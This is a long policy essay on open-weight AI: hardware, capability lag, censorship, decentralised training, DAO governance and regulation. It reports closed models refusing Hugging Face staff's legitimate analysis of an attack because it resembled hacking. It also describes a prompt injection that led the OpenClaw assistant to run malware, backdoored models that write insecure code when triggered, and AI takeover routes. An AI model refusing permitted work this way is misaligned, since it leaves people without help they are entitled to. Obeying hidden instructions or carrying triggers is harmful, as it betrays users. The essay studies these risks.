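Open weights are enough to protect users from a model's withdrawal. A provider can retire a model, exclude a country or quietly change the model's instructions, as xAI did with Grok. Someone who keeps a copy of the weights will have the same model next year, and if one hosting company drops it, another can run it. The model's faults will also remain until the user replaces it, and some licences restrict what people may legally do with it.

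Users can also modify an open-weight model by training it further on their own examples, on rented hardware if necessary. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software. It describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and whose licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. The report also describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, which requires a model that runs on the phone itself.

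| Benefit | Open weights on a rented server | Model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| No outsider can read the conversation | Only if sealed hardware works as promised | Yes, apart from web searches and other online services |
| Nobody can withdraw or alter the model | Yes, if the user keeps a copy and can find a host | Yes |
| The user can retrain the model | Yes | Yes, if the model is small |
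| The user can leave the provider | Yes, by moving to another host | Yes, without needing a host |
| The model works without the internet | No | Yes |

The option to leave an AI provider can help even customers who stay, because a provider that fears losing them has a reason to treat them well. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks. OpenRouter's users probably switch more readily than most customers, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy.

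On 16 August DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Because the weights are open, its customers can look for another company that runs the same models more cheaply, whereas customers of a closed provider would have to pay the higher price or change models.

For many firms, the main barrier to leaving closed AI providers is the work of running a model themselves. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent of respondents used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, meaning use in a finished product. When asked about obstacles, 27 per cent named infrastructure costs and 17 per cent named poor performance.

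### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit into memory that the processor can reach quickly. Users often shrink a model by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, at some cost in quality. There are 8 bits in a byte, so:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 48 billion parameters at that precision, less than 2 per cent of the model.

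A graphics card can't use all its memory for a model's parameters, because it also has to hold the conversation so far and the supporting software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assumes that a compressed parameter takes 0.54 bytes in practice, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 14.6 gigabytes for them. Working memory for a conversation of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 7.1 gigabytes and the software takes another 2.1, which brings the total to 23.8. On these assumptions, a card with 32 gigabytes can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

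Long conversations reduce the limit further. Some models now write 20,000 tokens while working through a hard problem, which Epoch estimates would need about 16 gigabytes of working memory. A 24-gigabyte card would then have room for only about 11 billion parameters, unless the user also compressed the working memory. But Buterin fits a 35-billion-parameter model onto a 24-gigabyte card, so Epoch's limit is a rough guide.

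Running K3 at home would take at least 44 of the 32-gigabyte cards. At the 2025 price of just under $2,500 each, the cards alone would cost about $110,000, and K3 would leave no memory free on them for a conversation. A newspaper or a university could afford this, but very few households could. K3 would also fill 18 H100 chips, two more than the MIRI draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility, though newer chips with more memory would reduce the number needed.

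### What a good laptop can do

Buterin tried two sizes of Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on three machines. He finds anything below 50 tokens a second too slow to be worth using.

| Machine | 35 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an Nvidia 5090 card (24 GB) | 90 tokens a second | does not fit |
| Laptop with an AMD chip (128 GB) | 51 tokens a second | 18 tokens a second |
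| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine (128 GB) | 60 tokens a second | 22 tokens a second |

The bigger model fits on the machines with more memory but runs too slowly for him. He suggests that people who can't afford such a laptop could buy one machine with friends and all connect to it. That is cheaper, but whoever looks after the machine may be able to read the others' conversations.

The smaller model wrote a flashcard program and a game of Snake at the first attempt. It also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometres, when it is actually 2,768. It kept making mistakes when Buterin asked it to implement a piece of cryptography in an unusual programming language. He tried to write the code by hand, gave up and sent the problem to Anthropic's Claude, which solved it at once. He considers laptop models good enough for transcription, translation, summaries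 and proofreading, but far too weak for many of the tasks he cares about most. So even a determined, technically skilled user depends on a closed provider for his hardest work.

Whoever owns the machine is also responsible for its security. An assistant that can read email and run programs may obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Security researchers showed this by asking OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, to summarise some pages, one of which contained instructions to download and run a malicious program. In another check, researchers found malicious instructions in about 15 per cent of the add-ons they examined. Buterin confines his model to chosen folders and lets it send messages to other people only after he approves each one. He warns readers not to copy his setup and assume it is secure.

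Buterin worries that an open model's weights may hide a trigger that would make it serve its creator, the kind of secret loyalty that a central project might also plant. He points out that almost all open models are open only in their weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Finke and Casper found strong evidence that DeepSeek's models favour DeepSeek, and running such a model at home would not remove the bias. Owners can at least examine or retrain the weights, but few know how.

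### How far open models trail closed ones

The best general estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap had not been closing.

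To decide whether a closed model was "significantly" ahead, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. If the open model has to score higher on the original index, the delay grows to six months. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scores 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on the original scores.

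The average difference in score was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Users may therefore find the gap larger than "four months" suggests.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true delay is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. And the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't include those in the comparison.

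Mozilla estimates a similar lag, 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla calculates that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can, so if the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, an open one can handle a task of about seven hours. Mozilla also estimates that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because Mozilla calls its method a simplified reproduction and Epoch's figures don't show this trend.

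*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the lag of open models by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the lag for the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, so an open model can match a fairly recent closed model and still be well behind the newest.

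Open models are further behind in some specialised skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them about seven months behind in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The cyber figure, published in October 2026, matters most for anyone who hopes to defend themselves with an open model.

| Comparison | Delay | Date of the figures |
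|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter count | January to May 2026 |
| Open and closed models, length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, Artificial Analysis index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | 3.4 months | June 2026 |
| Open and closed models, cyber capabilities (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
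| Models on one gaming card and the frontier (Epoch AI) | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 |

### How far a home computer trails the frontier

The last row of the table covers models that people can run at home. Epoch AI drew a trend line through the scores over time of the best open models that fit on a single top gaming card, then measured the average gap between that line and the equivalent one for the best models of any kind. This gap already compares home models directly with the frontier, so adding the four months to it would be a mistake.

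Home models trailed the frontier by about seven months on two tests of academic knowledge, about six on the Artificial Analysis index, and about twelve on LM Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. This fits Epoch's warning that developers often optimise small models for particular benchmarks. However, home models were also improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena.

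Those figures are more than a year old, but a rough check against newer data gives a similar result. Epoch's index includes a hosted model that appears to be the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen that Buterin runs on his laptop. It was released in February 2026 and scores 144.9, though the compressed copy on a laptop may do slightly worse. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, at least ten months earlier. By late April 2026 the best closed models scored about 159, which put the Qwen model about 14 points behind them. The best open model on any hardware was 8 points behind.

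Mozilla found a similar pattern on the Artificial Analysis index in September. The best model that could run on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that could run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. Most people who say open models have nearly caught up mean models that won't run on a home computer.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin believes that technology is deeply good because humanity is, according to a quotation in Fortune (Roberts, 2023), but he doesn't want to speed up all technology equally. He calls his alternative d/acc. In 2023 he said the "d" could stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, and in *d/acc* (2025) he expanded the name to "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that people should speed up technologies that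 make it easier to protect than to attack, and choose those that don't give more power to a central authority.

He thinks decentralisation depends on defence. People who can easily protect themselves, as he thinks they could in mountainous Switzerland, can live without a strong ruler. If attack is easy, he expects everyone to fight until the strongest wins and rules the rest. A technology that makes defence easier therefore protects free institutions, even if nobody designed it for a political purpose.

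Buterin illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. People carry devices that test the air for the virus, buildings filter their air, and hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions. A local AI assistant recommends restaurants with safe air, using data collected by thousands of devices and kept private with cryptography. The outbreak ends within two months because enough people put on a mask when their device beeps or stay home when they test positive. Most of the protection comes from filters, tests and masks, and the assistant plays a small part.

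He has a similar list for AI. He thinks that if AI took over the world, it would do so by hacking computers, creating a terrible disease, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. He therefore wants better computer security, better protection against disease, and tools that help people judge what they read. He doesn't think giving everyone a model is enough, and he criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. In his view, their approach might prevent a dictatorship by the group they fear but still leave the world open to catastrophe, and it might also let someone pose as everybody's protector and then stay in power.

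People who work on AI safety told Buterin that defences could take decades to develop, while superintelligence might arrive within a few years. He found this the most convincing criticism of his 2023 essay and responded by proposing legal liability for harm. He would prefer to hold users liable, but would also include those who develop an AI, offer it as a service or own equipment that it hijacks. As a stronger measure, he would accept a way to pause most of the world's industrial AI hardware. He acknowledged that some users would be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe. This is a particular problem with people who run models at home.

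Buterin considers liability and the pause to be stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. Epoch's measurements suggest that the lag is closer to one year for language models. If so, such measures give less time to build defences than he assumed.

His 2026 post applies the same ideas to his own computer. He opposes centralised corporate AI, but he also objects to "local open source" software that leaves its users vulnerable to attack. He hopes AI on a person's own machine will recognise scams and resist manipulative websites, since the most capable software would then work for the user.

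### The case for activists, and Meta's version

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein (2026) of the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, a government can ask the company for her questions, and a spy or a dishonest employee might steal them. She may not be able to pay for the service either, because closed providers usually want a credit card from a bank they trust. She can download an open-weight model for free and plan the protest on her own laptop.

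The foundation has worked with dozens of activists over the past year. Gladstein has seen them use AI assistants to build online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. These projects are useful, and small groups could rarely afford them before. He doesn't measure whether they changed what any government did, and the protest that forces the authorities to respond is part of his imagined story.

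Gladstein calls local AI "the holy grail" but admits that it is still at an early stage, and that the models a phone can run are too weak for the personal agents activists need. A dissident with an expensive laptop can do more, though the police can still seize it or put spyware on it. Those without one must rent a server, which again means paying and relying on a host that may be able to read their plans. Gladstein's argument about privacy is sound for people who can run the model themselves, and for someone facing prison, a weaker private model may well be better than a stronger one that could expose her.

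Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 essay, that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on handouts from its output. He said Meta wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence that would help them pursue their own goals. He expected people to reach it mainly through devices such as glasses that see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears. He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open.

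Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and already sells smart glasses, so it would profit from an assistant that accompanies people all day and learns what they want. The essay didn't promise that people would run the assistant on their own hardware. An assistant on Meta's servers could know its user well, but Meta could still read the conversations, change the model or switch it off. When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, outsiders could use it only through the company's service, though Meta has published open weights both before and since. Zuckerberg may be right that widely shared AI is better for people than central automation, but they would still depend on Meta unless they controlled the machine or the weights.

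### From owning a model to having power

Gladstein and Zuckerberg both quickly conclude that having capable AI gives people power. For many purposes, they are right. A translation doesn't get worse because somebody else owns a better translator, and a cassava farmer loses nothing if a laboratory in California has a model a year ahead of the one on the farmer's phone. With capable AI, people can read, learn, write software and run a small organisation while relying less on others who might refuse to help.

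In a contest, how much a person's AI helps depends on how it compares with the other side's. Suppose a government uses a new closed model to look for flaws in its critics' computers. The critics' best open model is six or seven months behind in cyber skills, so it may miss flaws the government's model has already found. The government can also run far more copies. If it ran 100,000, each as fast as the one on Buterin's laptop, they would produce as much text in a second as the laptop does in 28 hours.

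A short delay could also become more serious. A four-month lead is modest at today's pace, but it would contain as much progress as 40 months do now if a laboratory's AI made its research ten times faster and open developers could not speed up in the same way. The laboratory might not release the result, and then nobody outside would know how far behind they were.

Much of a state's power has little to do with AI assistants. Local AI may help a dissident plan a better protest, but the police can still jail the dissident. The fear about a central AI project was that a ruler with AI soldiers and officials would no longer need people's cooperation. Giving those people local AI doesn't restore that need, but it can help them organise while the ruler still depends on human soldiers and officials, as Wolfgang Kapp did in 1920. Local AI is therefore probably most useful before the state has automated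 its own work.

Customers have more power over companies than citizens have over such a state, because they can leave. The rise of DeepSeek on OpenRouter suggests that some do. But the threat of leaving is weaker where closed models are still ahead. In tests of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. A law firm might well pay for that difference. Customers who leave can reduce a company's income and perhaps its prices, but they can't see what it does with a model it keeps for itself. If that model earned enough money without them, the company could ignore the threat.

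Open weights let outside researchers look inside a model for hidden goals without asking its developer, and the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that such access matters. But researchers can do this only with published models, and the model a company or government would use to seize power is unlikely to be published.

Buterin's approach avoids part of this problem because it requires only that defence be easier than attack, not that a citizen match the strongest AI. Encryption already works this way, since an ordinary phone can scramble a message so well that no government could unscramble it by trying every key. He hopes AI will soon write software along with mathematical proofs that the software does what it should, which would help weaker parties similarly. But proofs protect only the software they cover, and a state that can't break into a phone can still arrest its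 owner. If AI makes most kinds of defence as easy as encryption, people with older and smaller models could defend themselves against much stronger ones. If it mostly helps attackers, local AI will still give its owners privacy and useful help, but it won't protect them from whoever has the best model.

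## What stays concentrated when models are open

People who run an open-weight model at home no longer depend on an AI company's servers, but they still depend on whoever hosted the download, trained the model and made the chips. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, surveys the alternatives at each step. It draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study them, and on nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. It concludes that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, while working alternatives exist at every other step.

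That finding concerns what is possible, and a working system may have very few users. The builders of some of the alternatives wrote the three case studies. At several steps, one company or country still supplies most of what people use, even though other suppliers exist.

### The download site

Hugging Face is the main place to get open models, and the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* calls it "a crucial global hub". Even the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, downloaded a Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and ran them on its own servers.

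Hugging Face can remove a model from its site but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its pages there, including the one for the popular image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Software that fetched the model from that address stopped working, and other users soon uploaded copies. A substitute copy could have been altered, so careful users compare its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, with the original's.

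Hosting is therefore probably the easiest step to replace. A government could still make a model much harder to find by ordering every large site to drop it, which would mostly affect people who hadn't downloaded it yet.

### Trusting the publisher

An engineer can read an ordinary program and find the line that sends a password to a stranger, but nobody can yet work out the combined effect of a model's billions of weights by reading them. Testing a model only shows users how it answers the questions they thought to ask. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, trained models to write insecure code when the year in the prompt changed, and those models would have passed most ordinary tests.

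US officials worry about hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, notes that nobody has given solid evidence for this. Cutting a model off from the network stops it from sending anything out, though it can still give bad answers.

Political censorship is easier to measure, because testers know which subjects to ask about. Chinese developers have to register AI services with the country's internet regulator before launch and keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. The lists are secret but very likely include Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. Chinese chat services also filter questions and answers with separate software. People who download the weights avoid those filters, but not any censorship the developer trained into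 the model.

In 2025, CAISI found that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it compared them with, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for one of them, V3.1, at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with its DeepSeek results because the questions changed.

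CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and the US Commerce Secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later published assessments also don't update the political findings. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only for capability and cost, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities.

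A private testing company put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to newer Chinese, American and other models in several languages (Ozerov 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead, which a user may be less likely to notice. But some criticised Beijing plainly, and GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China when questioned in Simplified Chinese, though the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Using an American model therefore doesn't entirely remove the problem.

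Owners of open weights can reduce such a bias. The American laboratory Nous Research retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on about 52.8 million tokens of text, a tiny fraction of its original training data. It reports that answers containing propaganda fell from 22 per cent to 1 per cent, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. Another company, CTGT, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts and found that the censorship had not carried over. Both companies tested their own work, and CTGT studied only one pair of models. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen lean less towards China, but that the original lean can still come through.

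Retraining also requires knowing what to correct. In October 2026 the company Hirundo reported that Qwen3-Coder writes more or less secure code depending on which client the instructions name. A programmer who had removed the model's views on Tiananmen might never check for this difference. The claim needs an independent check, because Hirundo publishes a modified version of the model and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports no outside replication by 1 November.

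### Depending on the next release

A publisher has influence over people who are waiting for its next model, even if its current one is harmless. The Swedish agency found that 39 per cent of the modified models developers created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Qwen. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

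Some national AI programmes build on the same base models. Rakuten, partly with Japanese government money, built what was then Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3. Outsiders discovered this from the model's configuration files. Singapore built its flagship model, Sea-Lion, on Qwen. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, which describes both cases, warns that an institution that can spread a resource can also "meter it".

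Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in July 2026, but in the same speech he asked for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government insists on both and has not yet decided how to balance them. China has commercial and strategic reasons to keep releasing open models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) attributes the country's focus on cheap open models largely to American export controls, which limited what Chinese companies could do with chips. If those controls eased, China might have less reason to release its models openly.

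Washington could also restrict the supply of Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes how American officials considered such limits in August. A developer in Singapore might therefore lose access to a future version of Qwen because of a decision by Beijing or Washington, without having a vote in either country.

### Training over the internet

People who don't want to depend on a publisher could train their own model together, but this is difficult because the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results. Each chip works through some of the data and calculates how the weights should change, and then all the chips combine their changes before continuing. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

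An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and a home connection that uploads 60 million bits a second. If each change to a parameter takes 32 bits, and every participant has to send and receive a full set:

time per update = 2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 8 days

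The training needs about 235,000 updates, so it would take around 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets participants communicate less often. Everyone starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately on different data for up to 500 steps. They then combine their changes into one new model and start again from that. Communicating once every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to ten. Participants can also compress what they send. Rounding each number to 4 bits instead of 32 would, in theory, cut the ten years to about 15 months. Some projects send only the largest changes and save the small ones for later.

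These savings make training less efficient, because the separate copies drift apart between exchanges. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis Research avoids this by giving each participant only some of the model's layers. Participants send one another intermediate results, compressed by a factor of up to 100. After its main training, a model can improve by attempting many problems and learning from its best attempts. This work is easier to share because volunteers can produce the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so a slow connection matters less.

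| Model | Organiser | Parameters | What participants shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Training from scratch, each with a full copy |
| Protocol Model | Pluralis Research | 8 billion | Training from scratch, each with some layers |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | Training from scratch |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | Attempts at problems, to improve an existing model |
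| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | Training from scratch, open to anyone with suitable hardware |

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of such models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant AI's technical report of March 2026 says its model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs it examined in late 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4.

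These projects were also less independent than they sound. Prime Intellect's paper on INTELLECT-1 describes 30 providers of computing power, whose machines each contained eight H100s. At the 2025 prices MIRI gives, the chips in each machine cost about $250,000. INTELLECT-2 used about 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, a model Alibaba had already trained.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest distributed training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. At those rates the gap shrinks fourfold each year, and Epoch calculates that it would close in about five and a half years.

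Volunteers may run out of chips before then. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training in 100 days, about the level of GPT-4. Bitcoin's network represents around $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From such comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that distributed runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger. If they grew twentyfold a year, they would reach even the upper limit in less than three years, and they would still be about a twentieth the size of frontier runs if those kept growing at their usual rate. Epoch doesn't expect them to catch up this decade. According to an opinion piece in Fair Observer, Jack Clark has acknowledged the progress in distributed training but noted that it is still behind the frontier.

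Pluralis Research is more optimistic, arguing in *Decentralized Training Looms* that no core technical obstacle remains. Epoch largely agrees about the technology, so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can persuade enough chip owners to lend their chips. Those who own the most can usually earn more by renting them out or training their own models.

Large companies can also use decentralised training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between communities training over the internet and one large company spreading a training run across several of its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. That would spread out the electricity demand but leave one owner in charge of the whole run.

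Publicly funded training has so far reached a larger scale than volunteer training. A Swiss public consortium trained a model called Apertus on a national supercomputer and released the weights, the data and the training code. Training its 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, some 13 times as much as Covenant-72B. Outsiders can examine the training data, so they don't have to trust the publisher as much. Apertus is still far below the frontier, and taxpayers have to keep paying if it is to have a successor.

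### Chips

Everyone who trains or runs a model needs chips, which have fewer alternative suppliers than any other part of AI. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and TSMC makes them, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power. The AI Now Institute describes these five companies as dominant, and *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls the hardware layer "extremely concentrated". Enthusiasts can copy an open model in an afternoon, but they can't build an advanced chip factory, which costs well over $10 billion.

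The chip makers' power comes mainly from controlling future sales. Someone who already owns a graphics card can normally keep using it whatever Nvidia or the US government decides. A country that loses access to new chips will fall behind over several years, which gives it time to look for another supplier.

China is the main test of how well that works. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese developers adapting models to domestic chips, and new software that competes with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. If these efforts succeed, buyers will have a second source of chips and software. That would be a real improvement for a newspaper in Nairobi, but it would still be choosing between two supply chains, each subject to a great power.

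### When token holders decide

People who pool their chips still have to decide what to train, who may join and who gets paid. Some projects handle part of this through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls. Covenant AI used one to coordinate its training run. Projects of this kind usually govern themselves through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online body whose members vote with digital tokens and whose rules run as software. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains that most DAOs give each token one vote, so members can buy influence.

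A small share of token holders often controls most of the votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis studied ten major DAOs in 2022 and found that less than 1 per cent of token holders had 90 per cent of the voting power. This probably overstates the problem a little, because an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers in one account. But exchanges can vote with those tokens. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blockchain for social media, and three exchanges used their customers' tokens to help him replace the people who ran the network.

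Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023) found that insiders, meaning people who worked on a project or helped to run it, on average held enough votes to control decisions in at least 7.5 per cent of the DAOs they examined. In about 20 per cent, insiders had decided at least one proposal on their own. Token ownership also shifted shortly before the vote on 1,202 of 8,116 proposals, or 15 per cent. Some of those transfers may have been innocent, but people buying or borrowing votes would produce the same pattern.

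Low turnout makes a vote cheaper to capture. In July 2024 a group of investors proposed that the lending project Compound give them tokens worth about $24 million to manage. They won by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Compound has 10 million tokens, so less than 7 per cent of them carried the decision. After an outcry the group agreed to cancel the transfer. In 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to obtain more than two thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, another financial project, and approved a proposal that emptied the project's funds.

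Many DAOs save on fees by voting on an ordinary website and recording only the result on the blockchain. Balietti and colleagues point out that whoever runs the project can then ignore the result, and that someone could tamper with the website's database.

A simple delay between buying tokens and voting with them would have stopped the Beanstalk attack. Projects can also let busy members delegate their votes, which raises turnout but may concentrate power in a few popular delegates. Quadratic voting weakens large holders by counting the square root of each holding:

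votes = √tokens

If votes equal the square root of tokens held, a holder with a million tokens gets 1,000 votes instead of a million. But if the same person splits the tokens evenly among 10,000 accounts, each account gets 10 votes, for a total of 100,000. The system only works if somebody can check that each account belongs to a different person, and whoever does the checking becomes a new authority that can be captured.

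Vitalik Buterin proposed in *Moving beyond coin voting governance* (2021) that projects limit what votes can change, give some votes to verified people or active contributors, and make it easy for a dissatisfied minority to copy the software and leave. The users who opposed Sun left this way, copying Steem's ledger without his tokens and starting a new network called Hive. Members of an AI project could also leave with a copy of the weights, but the majority would keep its chips, and the minority would have to find others before it could train a successor.

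### What partial independence is worth

Supporters of open AI can accept nearly all of this and still think open models are worthwhile. Vance-Law and Bligen argue that the alternatives don't depend on matching the frontier. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes at length an essay which concedes that a handful of laboratories will go on making the most powerful models. The essay argues that many independent organisations deploying AI can still restrain these laboratories, because the laboratories then have to satisfy "many masters" and can't simply capture one regulator.

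In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, its staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack. The models refused because the work resembled hacking, so the staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) uses the case to argue for open weights. Its writer works for Reflection, which signed the open-weights letter that month, but the example is a good one. GLM-5.2 wasn't the strongest model available, and Hugging Face still depended on a Chinese publisher, but its staff could continue the analysis without asking an American company to change its rules.

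Partial independence also gives people time. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, Rakuten would still have its model and could spend a year or two looking for another base model.

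## Why widely held AI is harder to govern

Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it, whatever the Chinese government decides. That includes Rakuten, but also people a regulator would want to stop.

### What a regulator loses

Suppose a company discovers that customers are using its hosted model to write malicious software. It can read their requests, close their accounts, change the model the same afternoon and, if nothing else works, withdraw it. A regulator can order any of these steps because the company controls every copy. Once the weights are public, nobody controls every copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes this loss of control as permanent. Users can also remove the safeguards a developer trained into an open-weight model.

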